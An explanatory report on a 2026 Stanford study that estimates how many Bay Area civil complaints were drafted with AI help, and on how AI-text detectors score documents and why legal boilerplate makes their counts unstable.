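# How a 2026 Stanford study detected AI-drafted text in Bay Area civil complaints

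## The study, the courts and the question it asked

Stanford University researchers reported on November 19, 2026 that more than a third of the civil complaints they examined from that year in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection lawsuits, show signs of AI-assisted drafting. A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. The figure comes from the paper *Detection Objection*, which covers four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the researchers' own summary, gives the result for Santa Clara, where the share was near zero in 2022. *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, a report by the Bay Area public broadcaster KQED, gives it for both counties.

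Two Stanford groups conducted the study. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) supports research on AI and its effects on society, and the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) works with public agencies on law, data and technology. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) quotes one co-author, the law professor Daniel Ho, on the findings. Ho is also RegLab's faculty director, according to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). The published accounts consulted do not name all the authors.

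AI-assisted text means text that a language model wrote, or that a person wrote and a model then substantially reworked. The definition excludes a complaint that a plaintiff wrote unaided after asking a chatbot about the law. The one-third figure leaves out debt collection cases, so it may differ considerably from the share of AI-assisted text among all civil complaints the two courts receive.

### Complaints and the courts that receive them

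A complaint states the facts the plaintiff alleges, the legal claims based on them, and what the plaintiff wants the court to do. A dismissed employee might give the dates of hiring and firing, name the statute the employer allegedly broke, and ask for lost wages. The plaintiff files the complaint with the court and has a copy delivered to the defendant, who must respond within a set time or risk losing by default. Every civil lawsuit starts with a complaint, so counting complaints, excluding amended versions, is a convenient way to count lawsuits.

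In California such a complaint normally goes to a superior court, and each of the state's 58 counties has one. Superior courts are trial courts, which hear the evidence, establish the facts and give the first decision. Higher courts hear any appeals. The civil cases in superior courts include contract disputes, injury claims and evictions, and the same courts also hear criminal, family and probate cases. Federal trial courts take a narrower range of cases, mainly claims under federal law and larger disputes between parties from different states.

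KQED notes that state trial courts handle nearly all of the country's cases, so most of AI's effect on the volume or quality of lawsuits will occur in courts like Santa Clara's. State courts received 12.5 million new civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million the year before, according to National Center for State Courts figures reported in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of the federal courts, drew on roughly 4.6 million non-prisoner civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, and state courts took in more than two and a half times that number in 2023 alone.

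People come to these courts with very unequal legal help. Landlords, lenders and other businesses usually file through lawyers. Many of the cases are small but matter a great deal to the people involved. Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* gives rent evictions, debt collection and mortgage foreclosures as examples. Many defendants in such cases never appear and lose by default.

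A self-represented, or *pro se*, litigant is a person who brings or defends a case without a lawyer. Panelists at a Stanford Law School conference in April 2026 said that three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer, according to Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. That number covers both sides of a case, and presumably many of these litigants are tenants and debtors being sued. Defendants do not write complaints, so a study of complaints observes only the self-represented people who start lawsuits. In the federal courts, *Pro Se Automation* found that the self-represented share of non-prisoner civil filings was historically about 11 percent and rose to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025.

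A chatbot is an obvious option for someone in that position. Ho told reporters that many self-represented litigants use generative AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library, and that it could improve complaints they would otherwise write with little access to legal knowledge. HAI's article also raises the concern that a wave of AI-generated cases could overwhelm the courts and delay justice for the people who most need it. Both outcomes depend on how many filings involve AI, and no one had estimated this for a state trial court until November 2026.

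### What fabricated citations had already shown

Courts knew that AI was in use because it left conspicuous mistakes. A language model can cite a court decision that does not exist, or attribute a quotation to a real decision that does not contain it. Lawyers call this a hallucinated citation. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* dates the first prominent instance in a US court to 2023. It also reports an early tally by the Paris-based researcher Damien Charlotin of 712 decisions worldwide about hallucinated content, some 90 percent of them written in 2025. By April 2026 Charlotin's count had passed 1,200, with about 800 from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*, a paper on AI and missing legal authority, cited a public tracker that listed 2,203 court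 matters, 1,264 of them from that year.

Trained lawyers made these errors too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and describes attorneys, judges and self-represented filers as all increasingly drafting with AI. In August 2026, CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* described a California civil case in which a former homeowner's lawyers had spotted hallucinations in the insurer's filings. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reported that a Los Angeles judge ordered an attorney for State Farm to pay $999.99, one cent below the sum that would have required a notice to the State Bar, over motions with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotes.

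None of this shows what share of filings were drafted with AI. A case enters such a tally only if the model invented something, somebody checked, and a judge put the matter on record, so an AI-drafted filing with sound citations is not counted. Complaints are especially likely to be missed because they mostly recite facts and often cite few court decisions or none. A rising tally may reflect more suspicious opponents and judges as well as more AI use. Nobody recorded how many filings in the same courts had no such problem, so the tally has no denominator.

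Rule-makers acted without a measurement of AI use in court filings. California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, and the State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. The growth in state civil cases in 2022 and 2023 came from contract disputes and had no obvious economic cause, which hinted at AI use, but Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators do not know for certain whether generative AI is behind any of the increase.

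Researchers had begun to examine the text of complaints in the federal courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that one federal study's first recommendation was to repeat the study with state court data, and adds that the lack of access to justice is most acute in state courts. The Stanford researchers say theirs is the first attempt in state trial courts.

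### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Researchers estimate AI use in filings that contain no mistake that reveals it by using a detector, a program that scores how closely a text resembles AI writing. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-written, and the detector will misclassify some texts at any threshold.

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a court receives 100 filings. Thirty contain AI-assisted text and 70 are entirely human work. A detector goes through them with these results:

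| | AI-assisted | Human-written | All filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 63 | 69 |
| All filings | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The prevalence is the share of all filings in the group that contain AI-assisted text, here 30 of 100, or 30 percent. It does not depend on the detector. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, here 24 of 30, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, here 7 of 70, or 10 percent. In the table, 7 of the 31 flags are wrong, or about 23 percent. Readers often confuse this share of wrong flags with the false positive rate.

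A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. Researchers usually choose how many false alarms they can accept, then measure how much AI text the detector still catches. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detectors for mathematical writing, allowed one false alarm per thousand human texts. At that setting, the best of a group of simple classifiers caught only about 31 percent of the proofs from leading AI models.

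*IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI detection in long-form writing, used the scores of 80,000 human-written documents to set its threshold so that 1 percent of them would be wrongly flagged as AI-drafted. That rate therefore applies to human writing of the same kind. On a different kind of writing, such as breach-of-contract complaints, the same threshold could wrongly flag a much larger or smaller share of human texts. Finding the rate for complaints would require testing the threshold on complaints known to be written by humans.

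### The share of many filings and the origin of one

A detector's scores can be used to estimate fairly well what share of a large set of filings is AI-assisted, which is useful to a court administrator planning staff or a legislator thinking about self-represented litigants. The same scores are a poor way for a judge to determine whether one suspicious filing is AI-assisted.

In the illustration above, the detector flagged 31 filings when 30 were AI-assisted, so its estimate of the AI-assisted share was off by one percentage point. The estimate was that close only because the errors happened to nearly cancel, with 7 human filings wrongly flagged and 6 AI-assisted filings missed. This doesn't help a judge looking at an individual flagged filing, because nearly one in four is human work and the flag doesn't show which.

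If only 10 of the 100 filings are AI-assisted, the same detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 human-written ones, for a total of 17 flags. Counting the flags would overstate the AI-assisted share by 7 percentage points, and more than half the flags are wrong, even though the detector's error rates have not changed. An administrator who knows the detection rate and the false positive rate can work backward from 17 flags to 10 AI-assisted filings, but cannot tell from this calculation which 8 of the 17 flagged filings a model helped write.

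The Stanford estimate applies to groups of complaints and does not identify which plaintiffs or lawyers used AI. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study by other researchers that examined federal complaints for surface features common in AI prose, similarly describes its goal as "not to prove individual AI use". It treats its measure as a proxy for visible signs of AI drafting.

The accuracy of an estimate of the AI-drafted share based on detector flags depends on the error rates used to calculate it, and nobody could look up those rates for legal filings. HAI reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To learn how detectors perform on court documents, the researchers needed filings whose origin they already knew. For the AI-drafted examples, they used the documented hallucination cases, which they built into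 a benchmark called PhantomDocket.

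## How AI-text detectors score a document

Stanford HAI's article on the court study names two existing detectors, Pangram and EditLens. Pangram is a commercial product of Pangram Labs. Researchers at Pangram Labs built EditLens with university colleagues as a research model that estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. Both are classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts by training on many examples of known origin. A classifier receives only the finished text, so it has no information about how the author worked.

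### From a text to a label

Pangram splits a long document into passages and scores each one. It then combines the results into a figure for the whole document and applies a threshold to turn that figure into a label.

The passages, which the company calls windows or segments, let the program identify AI text in a document partly written by a person. Where the document is divided can affect the result. In May 2026 the company changed how Pangram 3.3 divides longer documents but did not change the classifier. The change affects only documents longer than 450 words, according to Pangram (2026), but a typical complaint is longer than that.

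The classifier gives each passage a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for text that more closely resembles AI writing. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier as a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. The network learns from examples rather than from a list of suspicious words. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights so that AI examples score higher and human examples score lower. The network has so many weights that a user usually can't tell which feature of a passage produced a high score.

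Pangram's *Inference API*, its documentation for programmers, gives a sample result for a document of ten segments. The detector labels seven segments AI-generated, two AI-assisted and one human, and the corresponding shares of the document are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. It labels the whole document "Mixed". Pangram (2026) explains in a user guide that a result of 50 percent means that half of the document contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing. People easily misread such figures as the probability that AI was involved.

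A researcher who wants to count AI documents still has to reduce such a result to yes or no, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave AI-assisted text half weight and treated a document as AI if the total reached 0.5. By their rule the sample document scores

0.70 + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80

and counts as AI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, accepted only a clean "AI" verdict as a detection in its own 2026 test. By that rule the same document, with its "Mixed" label, counts as a miss. Anyone estimating prevalence has to make a similar choice, and complaints that are only partly AI-drafted move in or out of the total with it.

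### Counting markers and measuring predictability

People who suspect AI writing often point to dashes, favored words such as "delve", or sentences of nearly equal length. A program can count such markers directly, as *The New Pro Se* did with surface features of federal complaints. Anyone can repeat the count and see what produced it, which is an advantage over a neural network's score. But people use dashes too, and how many they use depends on what they are writing.

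Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested how well such markers carry over from one kind of text to another. They calculated 14 features, including average sentence length, the share of punctuation and the variety of vocabulary, for about 45,000 human and AI texts. The texts were Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, and answers and stories from Reddit. A simple classifier weighted each feature and added up the results. It distinguished human from AI text with more than 90 percent accuracy in nearly every comparison, but only 79 percent for one of the eight AI models.

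The only consistently useful features were lexical diversity and entropy. Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a text, and entropy is higher when a text uses its vocabulary more evenly. AI texts had more of both. Punctuation was moderately useful but less stable, so a count of dashes may work for one kind of document and fail for another. Average sentence length contributed little.

The features were much less useful for detecting human writing that a model had edited. Shan and colleagues had three models edit human documents using 31 instructions. The edited versions had only slightly more varied vocabulary than the originals and lower entropy, whereas fully AI-written text has higher entropy than human text. A marker count tuned on fully AI-written documents could easily miss a complaint that a person drafted and a chatbot reworked.

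Older detectors measured how predictable each word is. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and choosing among the likelier ones, so its output tends to contain few surprises. A detector can run a text through a language model and record the probability of each word given the words before it. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

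perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if every word in a text had a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity would be 10, and if every word had a probability of one in a hundred, it would be 100. The detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. The original version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined perplexity with burstiness, which is how much predictability varies across the text. DetectGPT, a research method, makes small changes to a text and checks whether the original wording is much more probable than the altered versions.

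Some human writing is also very predictable. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example. Language models have seen it in training and can easily predict its words, so a perplexity detector can misclassify it as AI output. The report also cites 2023 research that found commercial detectors biased against people writing in English as a second language, perhaps because simpler wording is easier to predict. The probability methods did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from weaker models.

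### How Pangram learns

Emi and Spero trained Pangram to distinguish human from AI text using examples of both. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For the human texts they used in training, they had language models write counterparts on the same subject and of about the same length. They call the instruction a mirror prompt. For a review, the prompt gives the model the name of the business, the star rating and an approximate word count. For an essay, they asked a model to suggest a title for the human essay and then write a new essay under that title. Without this matching, a classifier might learn that AI texts are shorter or favor certain subjects, which would be of little use on new documents.

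Adding more of these pairs stopped helping at around 40,000 examples for each kind of text, because most examples were too easy. Emi and Spero ran a first version of the classifier on the pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They added these to the training set along with an AI counterpart for each, retrained the classifier, and repeated the cycle until it stopped improving. This process, called hard negative mining, cut the false positive rate on human documents held back for testing from 2.29 percent to 0.02 percent, averaged over the kinds of text.

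The technique requires many human-written documents to search for mistakes. Reviews made up 15 million of these documents, books another 7 million, student writing 23,000 and email 16,000. The listed categories do not include legal documents.

Pangram's results on email suggest how much a detector can improve by training on the kind of text it will score. When its training set contained no email, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the messages in a large archive from the energy company Enron and missed about 2 percent of AI-written equivalents. After training on the rest of the archive, it made no errors on a test set of 1,000 messages.

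These details come from the 2024 version, which the company has since replaced several times. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.0041 percent of human documents, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34 percent of AI text. The company also reported that Pangram 4 caught 98.83 percent of AI text disguised by 13 common "humanizer" programs, according to The Decoder (2026). The company made all of these measurements itself.

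Pangram classifies text as human, AI-assisted or AI. The AI-assisted class is for a person's writing that a model has reworked. Glickenhaus and colleagues say version 4 is better than its predecessor at recognizing such text and at finding the boundaries between human and AI passages. Desai and colleagues explain that Pangram applies the AI-assisted label only when the editing exceeds a threshold, so a lightly corrected text should stay in the human class.

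Light edits by a language model can be enough to trigger a flag. *IdeaLens* reports that in one set of student essays, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6 percent when a model had made only minor corrections and 94.3 percent when a model had rewritten the essays but kept their content. A plaintiff who writes a complaint and has a chatbot fix the grammar might therefore be counted the same as one who had the chatbot write it.

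The format of a document can also cause errors. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the developer's documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations and reference sections outside the detector's scope and warns of stray characters and other artifacts from PDF files. Researchers usually receive court filings as PDFs. Pangram also acknowledged that the model before version 3.3 sometimes labeled the later segments of AI documents over 2,000 words as human.

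### EditLens and the amount of editing

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole text by the extent of AI editing, from 0 for human writing to 1 for fully AI-generated text. The paper argues that a choice between "human" and "AI" is often too crude, citing an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change the user's own text instead of producing a new one. If a person writes a paragraph and a chatbot rephrases every sentence, there is no sensible way to divide the words between the two.

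To create training examples, Thai and colleagues started with human reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages that predate the chatbots of 2022. They had AI models edit these texts, drawing on a collection of 303 instructions, and also write full AI counterparts. A program then measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. One of the two measures converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculates

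amount of editing = 1 − similarity

The second measure is the share of phrases in the edited version that have a close match in the original. The researchers asked three people with a lot of experience of AI writing to pick the more heavily edited text in each of 100 pairs. When the researchers treated each measure as a fourth judge, agreement was about 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is decent, but people and the measures still disagree in many cases.

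EditLens needs the original only during training. Afterward it estimates the amount of editing from the edited text alone. The researchers' best versions divide the scale into four bands, estimate the probability that the text belongs in each, and take the weighted average:

score = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄

Here p₁ is the probability of the first band and s₁ is the amount of editing it represents, and so on for the others. When the researchers edited documents with Grammarly, a writing assistant, the command to fix mistakes produced the lowest scores, and the commands to summarize or add detail produced the highest.

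The threshold depends on what the user wants to count. For the version trained on the first measure, Thai and colleagues set a threshold of 0.039 to separate purely human texts from any that AI had edited or written. They set it at 0.960 to separate fully AI-generated texts from everything else. A complaint with a score of 0.5 would count as AI at the first threshold but not at the second, and both thresholds are legitimate. Such a difference in settings could produce a very wide range of estimates from the same complaints.

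EditLens correctly classified about 94 percent of texts when separating human writing from text with any AI involvement, and about 90 percent when sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. It was somewhat less accurate on email and on text from an additional AI model, neither of which was in its training data.

Pangram has released two small EditLens models, along with the training data and code, for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine EditLens in ways they can't examine Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors are not independent, because the commercial one has used EditLens technology since version 3.0. If both flag the same complaint, the second flag adds less evidence than one from an unrelated detector would.

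Both detectors score a document on its wording, largely regardless of where the ideas came from. The *IdeaLens* researchers had people write 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. Pangram 4 flagged 8 percent of them and EditLens none. When AI models wrote documents from detailed outlines of human work, Pangram flagged 92.4 percent. The detectors are therefore fairly well suited to a study of AI-assisted drafting. A plaintiff who asks a chatbot about the law but writes the complaint unaided should get a low score, and one who gives a chatbot detailed notes to write up should get a high one.

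### An outside test from August 2025

Two researchers at the University of Chicago who declared no financial interest in the outcome compared four detectors on the same texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models then each wrote a matching set of similar length and content. The detectors were Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an open-source classifier called RoBERTa, which its developers had trained on output from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. With the threshold at 0.5 for all four, Jabarian and Imas found these error rates:

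| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | GPT-4.1 passages missed | Claude Opus 4 passages missed | Claude Sonnet 4 passages missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.31% | 2.16% | 1.51% | 2.72% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.25% | 2.91% | 0.85% | 1.46% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 16.06% | 37.33% | 18.77% | 2.70% |
| RoBERTa | 95.03% | 1.76% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 1.71% |

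Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages. GPTZero missed less AI text than Pangram from three of the four models, but it wrongly flagged about seven in every thousand human passages. RoBERTa missed very little AI text, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

Jabarian and Imas also chose a separate threshold for each detector and kind of text, the one with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. With those thresholds, Pangram missed at most 2 percent of the AI passages in any category and wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the human ones. This comparison makes all the detectors look more accurate than they are, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. The best thresholds for Pangram ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, so there's no obvious threshold to use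 for a new kind of document.

Each company uses its own scale, so a score of 0.7 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a policy cap, in which the user holds every detector to the same maximum false positive rate, say 0.5 percent, and compares how much AI text each one catches. Pangram was the only one of the four detectors to meet a 0.5 percent cap without losing accuracy. A school worried about false accusations might choose a stricter cap than a website trying to block fake reviews.

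The researchers also tried a cap of 0.01 percent, and Pangram still missed only about 1 percent of the text from most of the models. But 1,992 human passages are too few to confirm an error rate that low. By a common statistical rule, if there are no errors in n cases, the true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 1,992 passages, that limit is about 0.15 percent, or 15 times the cap.

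Two good detectors can disagree considerably on ordinary documents, whose origin nobody has verified. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled as AI and 500 that it had labeled as human. GPTZero labeled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI. The comparison can't show which detector was right.

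### Tests in 2026

Plain text from newer AI models was no harder to detect in Epoch AI's test, which used passages of about 500 words from blog posts, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram 3.3.2 caught all 297 passages that three recent models had written from a short, basic prompt, and it flagged none of the 495 human passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai caught nearly all of the AI passages, but Originality.ai also flagged 19 human passages.

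The detectors missed more AI text when Epoch AI showed the models five passages by a real author and asked for something new in the same style. Pangram missed 10 percent, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Pangram missed 25 percent of the scientific passages, including 16 of the 33 written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who pastes an old complaint into a chatbot and asks for a new one like it is doing something similar, perhaps without meaning to evade a detector.

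Larger collections of human text give a better check on false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on up to 750 words from each of 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period, and the detector flagged two pages. Pangram 4 caught only about 71 percent of the AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English. *IdeaLens* compared detectors on 19 sets of fully human and fully AI documents. Pangram 4 caught 97.3 percent of the AI documents on average with a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, and a small open version of EditLens caught 81.8 percent with a rate of 0.2 percent. Pangram 4's false positive rate in that comparison was about 70 times the company's own figure, though both may well be accurate for the texts on which they were measured.

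The broadest of these tests is from December 2026. Desai and colleagues, who include a researcher from Pangram Labs, used 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, academic writing, and Wikipedia and other web text. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 reliably human English documents and caught about 97 percent of the fully AI-generated ones. The researchers excluded non-English text and some web pages of doubtful origin when they measured false positives, so Pangram might produce more false positives on a messier collection. They did not score Pangram on human writing that AI had edited, because Pangram and the datasets define such text differently.

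The same study found that general-purpose AI models now match Pangram without special training. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a single document and a standard prompt, also caught 97 percent of the AI text and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. Unlike Pangram, these models can quote the phrases that influenced their judgment and explain why. They can also be cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

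The documents in the December study averaged 751 words, and many complaints are several times as long. Neither that study nor those by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas list court filings among the texts they tested.

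## Why legal complaints confuse detectors

Stanford HAI's article gives three reasons why detectors have trouble with legal documents. Legal writing has a narrower vocabulary than general language and repeats stock passages, known as boilerplate, so the text contains less evidence of whether AI wrote it. Commercial detectors may also have had no legal writing in their training data, which would make them worse at using that evidence.

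### How little a pleading paragraph reveals

The following paragraph, invented as an illustration, resembles those in many contract complaints:

> Plaintiff incorporates by reference the foregoing paragraphs as though fully set forth herein. On or about March 3, 2026, Plaintiff and Defendant entered into a written agreement. Plaintiff performed all obligations under the agreement, except those excused by Defendant's breach. Defendant breached the agreement by failing to pay $14,200 when due. As a direct and proximate result, Plaintiff has suffered damages in an amount to be proven at trial.

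To win a contract claim in California, a plaintiff must show that a contract existed, that the plaintiff did what it required or had an excuse for not doing so, that the defendant broke it, and that the plaintiff was harmed as a result. After the opening formula, the paragraph covers these points in order, one sentence each. Only the date, the sum and the failure to pay are specific to this dispute. Lawyers tend to copy the rest from earlier complaints because courts have already accepted the wording, and new wording would add risk for no benefit. A chatbot asked for a contract claim would probably produce nearly the same paragraph.

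That is a problem for a detector, which depends on differences between the choices people make and the choices models make. *SnapJudge* notes that a writer of ordinary prose can express an idea in many ways, and that a model's choices among them leave traces. The strength of such a trace is a ratio:

evidence = share of AI-written texts with the feature ÷ share of human-written texts with the feature

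In a hypothetical sample, the "direct and proximate result" sentence appears in 50 of 100 AI-drafted contract complaints and 45 of 100 human ones. The ratio is about 1.1, so the sentence barely helps a detector distinguish the two. A phrase that appears in 10 of the AI-drafted complaints and 1 of the human ones is more useful because its ratio is 10. Complaints also contain freer writing, mostly in the account of what happened, but it may be a small part of the document.

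Legal drafters repeat "Plaintiff" and "Defendant" because a court might take a second word for the same party to mean somebody else. In tests by Shan and colleagues, variety of vocabulary was one of the two features that consistently separated human from AI text, and the AI texts were more varied. Convention limits that variety in a complaint whether a person or an AI drafts it, so AI text could look more human there than it would elsewhere.

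Words common in AI text have a similar weakness as evidence. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" 6 times, but they did not test legal writing. Lawyers routinely use "consequently" and "additionally", so a detector that treats such words as signs of AI could misclassify a legal argument.

Some complaints have even less free text. On court forms, plaintiffs check boxes and fill in blanks, and the printed words are the same for everyone. *The New Pro Se* used filings from before chatbots to set its threshold for federal complaints, then measured how much the flagged share had risen. The net increase was 9.8 percent in a sample that included form complaints and 13.9 percent among complaints not written on forms. The printed text may make some AI use harder to detect, or people who fill in forms may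 use AI less, but the two figures don't show which explanation is right.

### What the detectors learned from

Stanford HAI says that commercial detectors' training data "may not have included legal writing". This is only a suspicion, but a reasonable one, because the 2024 and 2025 papers on Pangram and EditLens list no legal documents among the training texts.

The *SnapJudge* experiments suggest how much training on the right kind of text can matter, although they concern mathematics. The researchers removed passages from mathematical papers written before ChatGPT and had 15 AI models write replacements, giving each model the rest of the paper and an instruction to match its style. On passages from the five most advanced models, Pangram 4 detected 80 percent of the ordinary paragraphs but only 36 percent of the proofs. A version of EditLens detected 34 percent of the paragraphs and less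 than 1 percent of the proofs.

A mathematical proof is a bit like a pleading, with set phrases in a fairly fixed order. Most of the evidence of AI writing is still there, but the general-purpose detectors were failing to use it. When the researchers trained their own detector on tens of thousands of pairs of human and AI passages from mathematical papers, it caught 94 percent of the AI-written proofs while wrongly flagging one human passage in a thousand.

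If the same is true of complaints, missing training data is a bigger obstacle than boilerplate, and a detector trained on court filings might do well. The comparison is limited, though, because complaints have nothing equivalent to formulas. The way an author typesets formulas is a clue, and *SnapJudge* reports that detection fell sharply when they were removed.

The Stanford researchers expect detection to become more difficult "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style," according to KQED. A detector trained on today's AI-drafted complaints would need new examples as the models change.

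### Missed AI text and false alarms

Formulaic writing could cause a detector to flag a lawyer's predictable phrasing as AI-written, or to miss AI text because it resembles other complaints. Tests on professional writing suggest that missed AI text is the more common error at a commercial detector's standard settings.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ran the detector Pangram on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, and it wrongly flagged only one. But it missed 45 percent of abstracts rewritten by AI models in the health sciences, 33 percent in the life sciences, 31 percent in the physical sciences and 27 percent in the social sciences. The researchers counted a miss only when Pangram labeled an abstract fully human, so a label of "AI-assisted" counted as a detection. A stricter rule would have produced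 at least as many misses.

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the paper behind *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy (2026) applied a detector to 1,600 federal complaints. They call it only an "AI-content detector" in their summary of the results, but they thank Pangram Labs for access. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before AI drafting was available, so human boilerplate evidently does not trigger every detector. The test does not measure how many AI-drafted complaints it missed, because the origin of the later complaints is unknown.

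A researcher who suspects a detector is missing AI text can make it more sensitive, but doing so greatly changes the results for complaints.

### From 10 to 98 percent

One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. Since the complaints and the detector stayed the same, changes in AI use or differences between products can't explain the range.

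HAI reports that Pangram and EditLens either failed to detect AI automatically or needed extensive tuning, and that detection rates are especially poor in professional domains. The published accounts consulted do not identify the detector or settings that produced the 10 and 98 percent figures, or give detection rates for legal text. They also omit the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that the most sensitive setting flagged, which would show how many of the 980 flags in such a batch were likely to be false alarms.

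Several ordinary choices can change a count this much, alone or together. The most obvious is the threshold, whose effect depends on where the scores lie. In another invented example, 10 of 100 complaints score above 0.9, 80 score between 0.4 and 0.6, and 10 score below 0.1. The detector would flag 10 complaints at a threshold of 0.7 and 90 at a threshold of 0.3. If most scores were near 0 or 1, the same change would make little difference. A detector that finds little evidence either way may give many complaints middling scores, which would make the count unusually sensitive to the threshold.

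*SnapJudge* showed on real passages how much a detector's threshold matters. Pangram 4's standard labels identified 36 percent of the AI-written mathematical proofs. When the researchers applied their own threshold to the detector's scores, it caught 88 percent, still with only about one false alarm per thousand human passages. They set that threshold using 3,000 human passages, so it rests on about three false alarms and is not very precise. Even so, the standard threshold was clearly far too high for proofs. A threshold that suits news articles could be just as wrong for complaints, either too high or too low.

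### Whether AI-assisted text counts

Counting a middle label such as "AI-assisted" as AI has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. This choice matters most if many people use chatbots to tidy their own drafts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 before and after light editing by AI. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After editing, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. For lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80 percent and GPTZero 49 percent. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the researcher is trying to count.

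Counting the middle labels can also flag more text written without AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT was released. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they both counted mixed labels and accepted less confident results.

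The choice hardly matters for some collections. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) used Pangram on 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024. The detector put 29 in its highest category and found at least some AI text in 105, or 0.3 percent of the reports. A range of 88 percentage points, like the one in Santa Clara, is possible only if the classification of a very large number of documents depends on the settings.

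### From flagged passages to a flagged complaint

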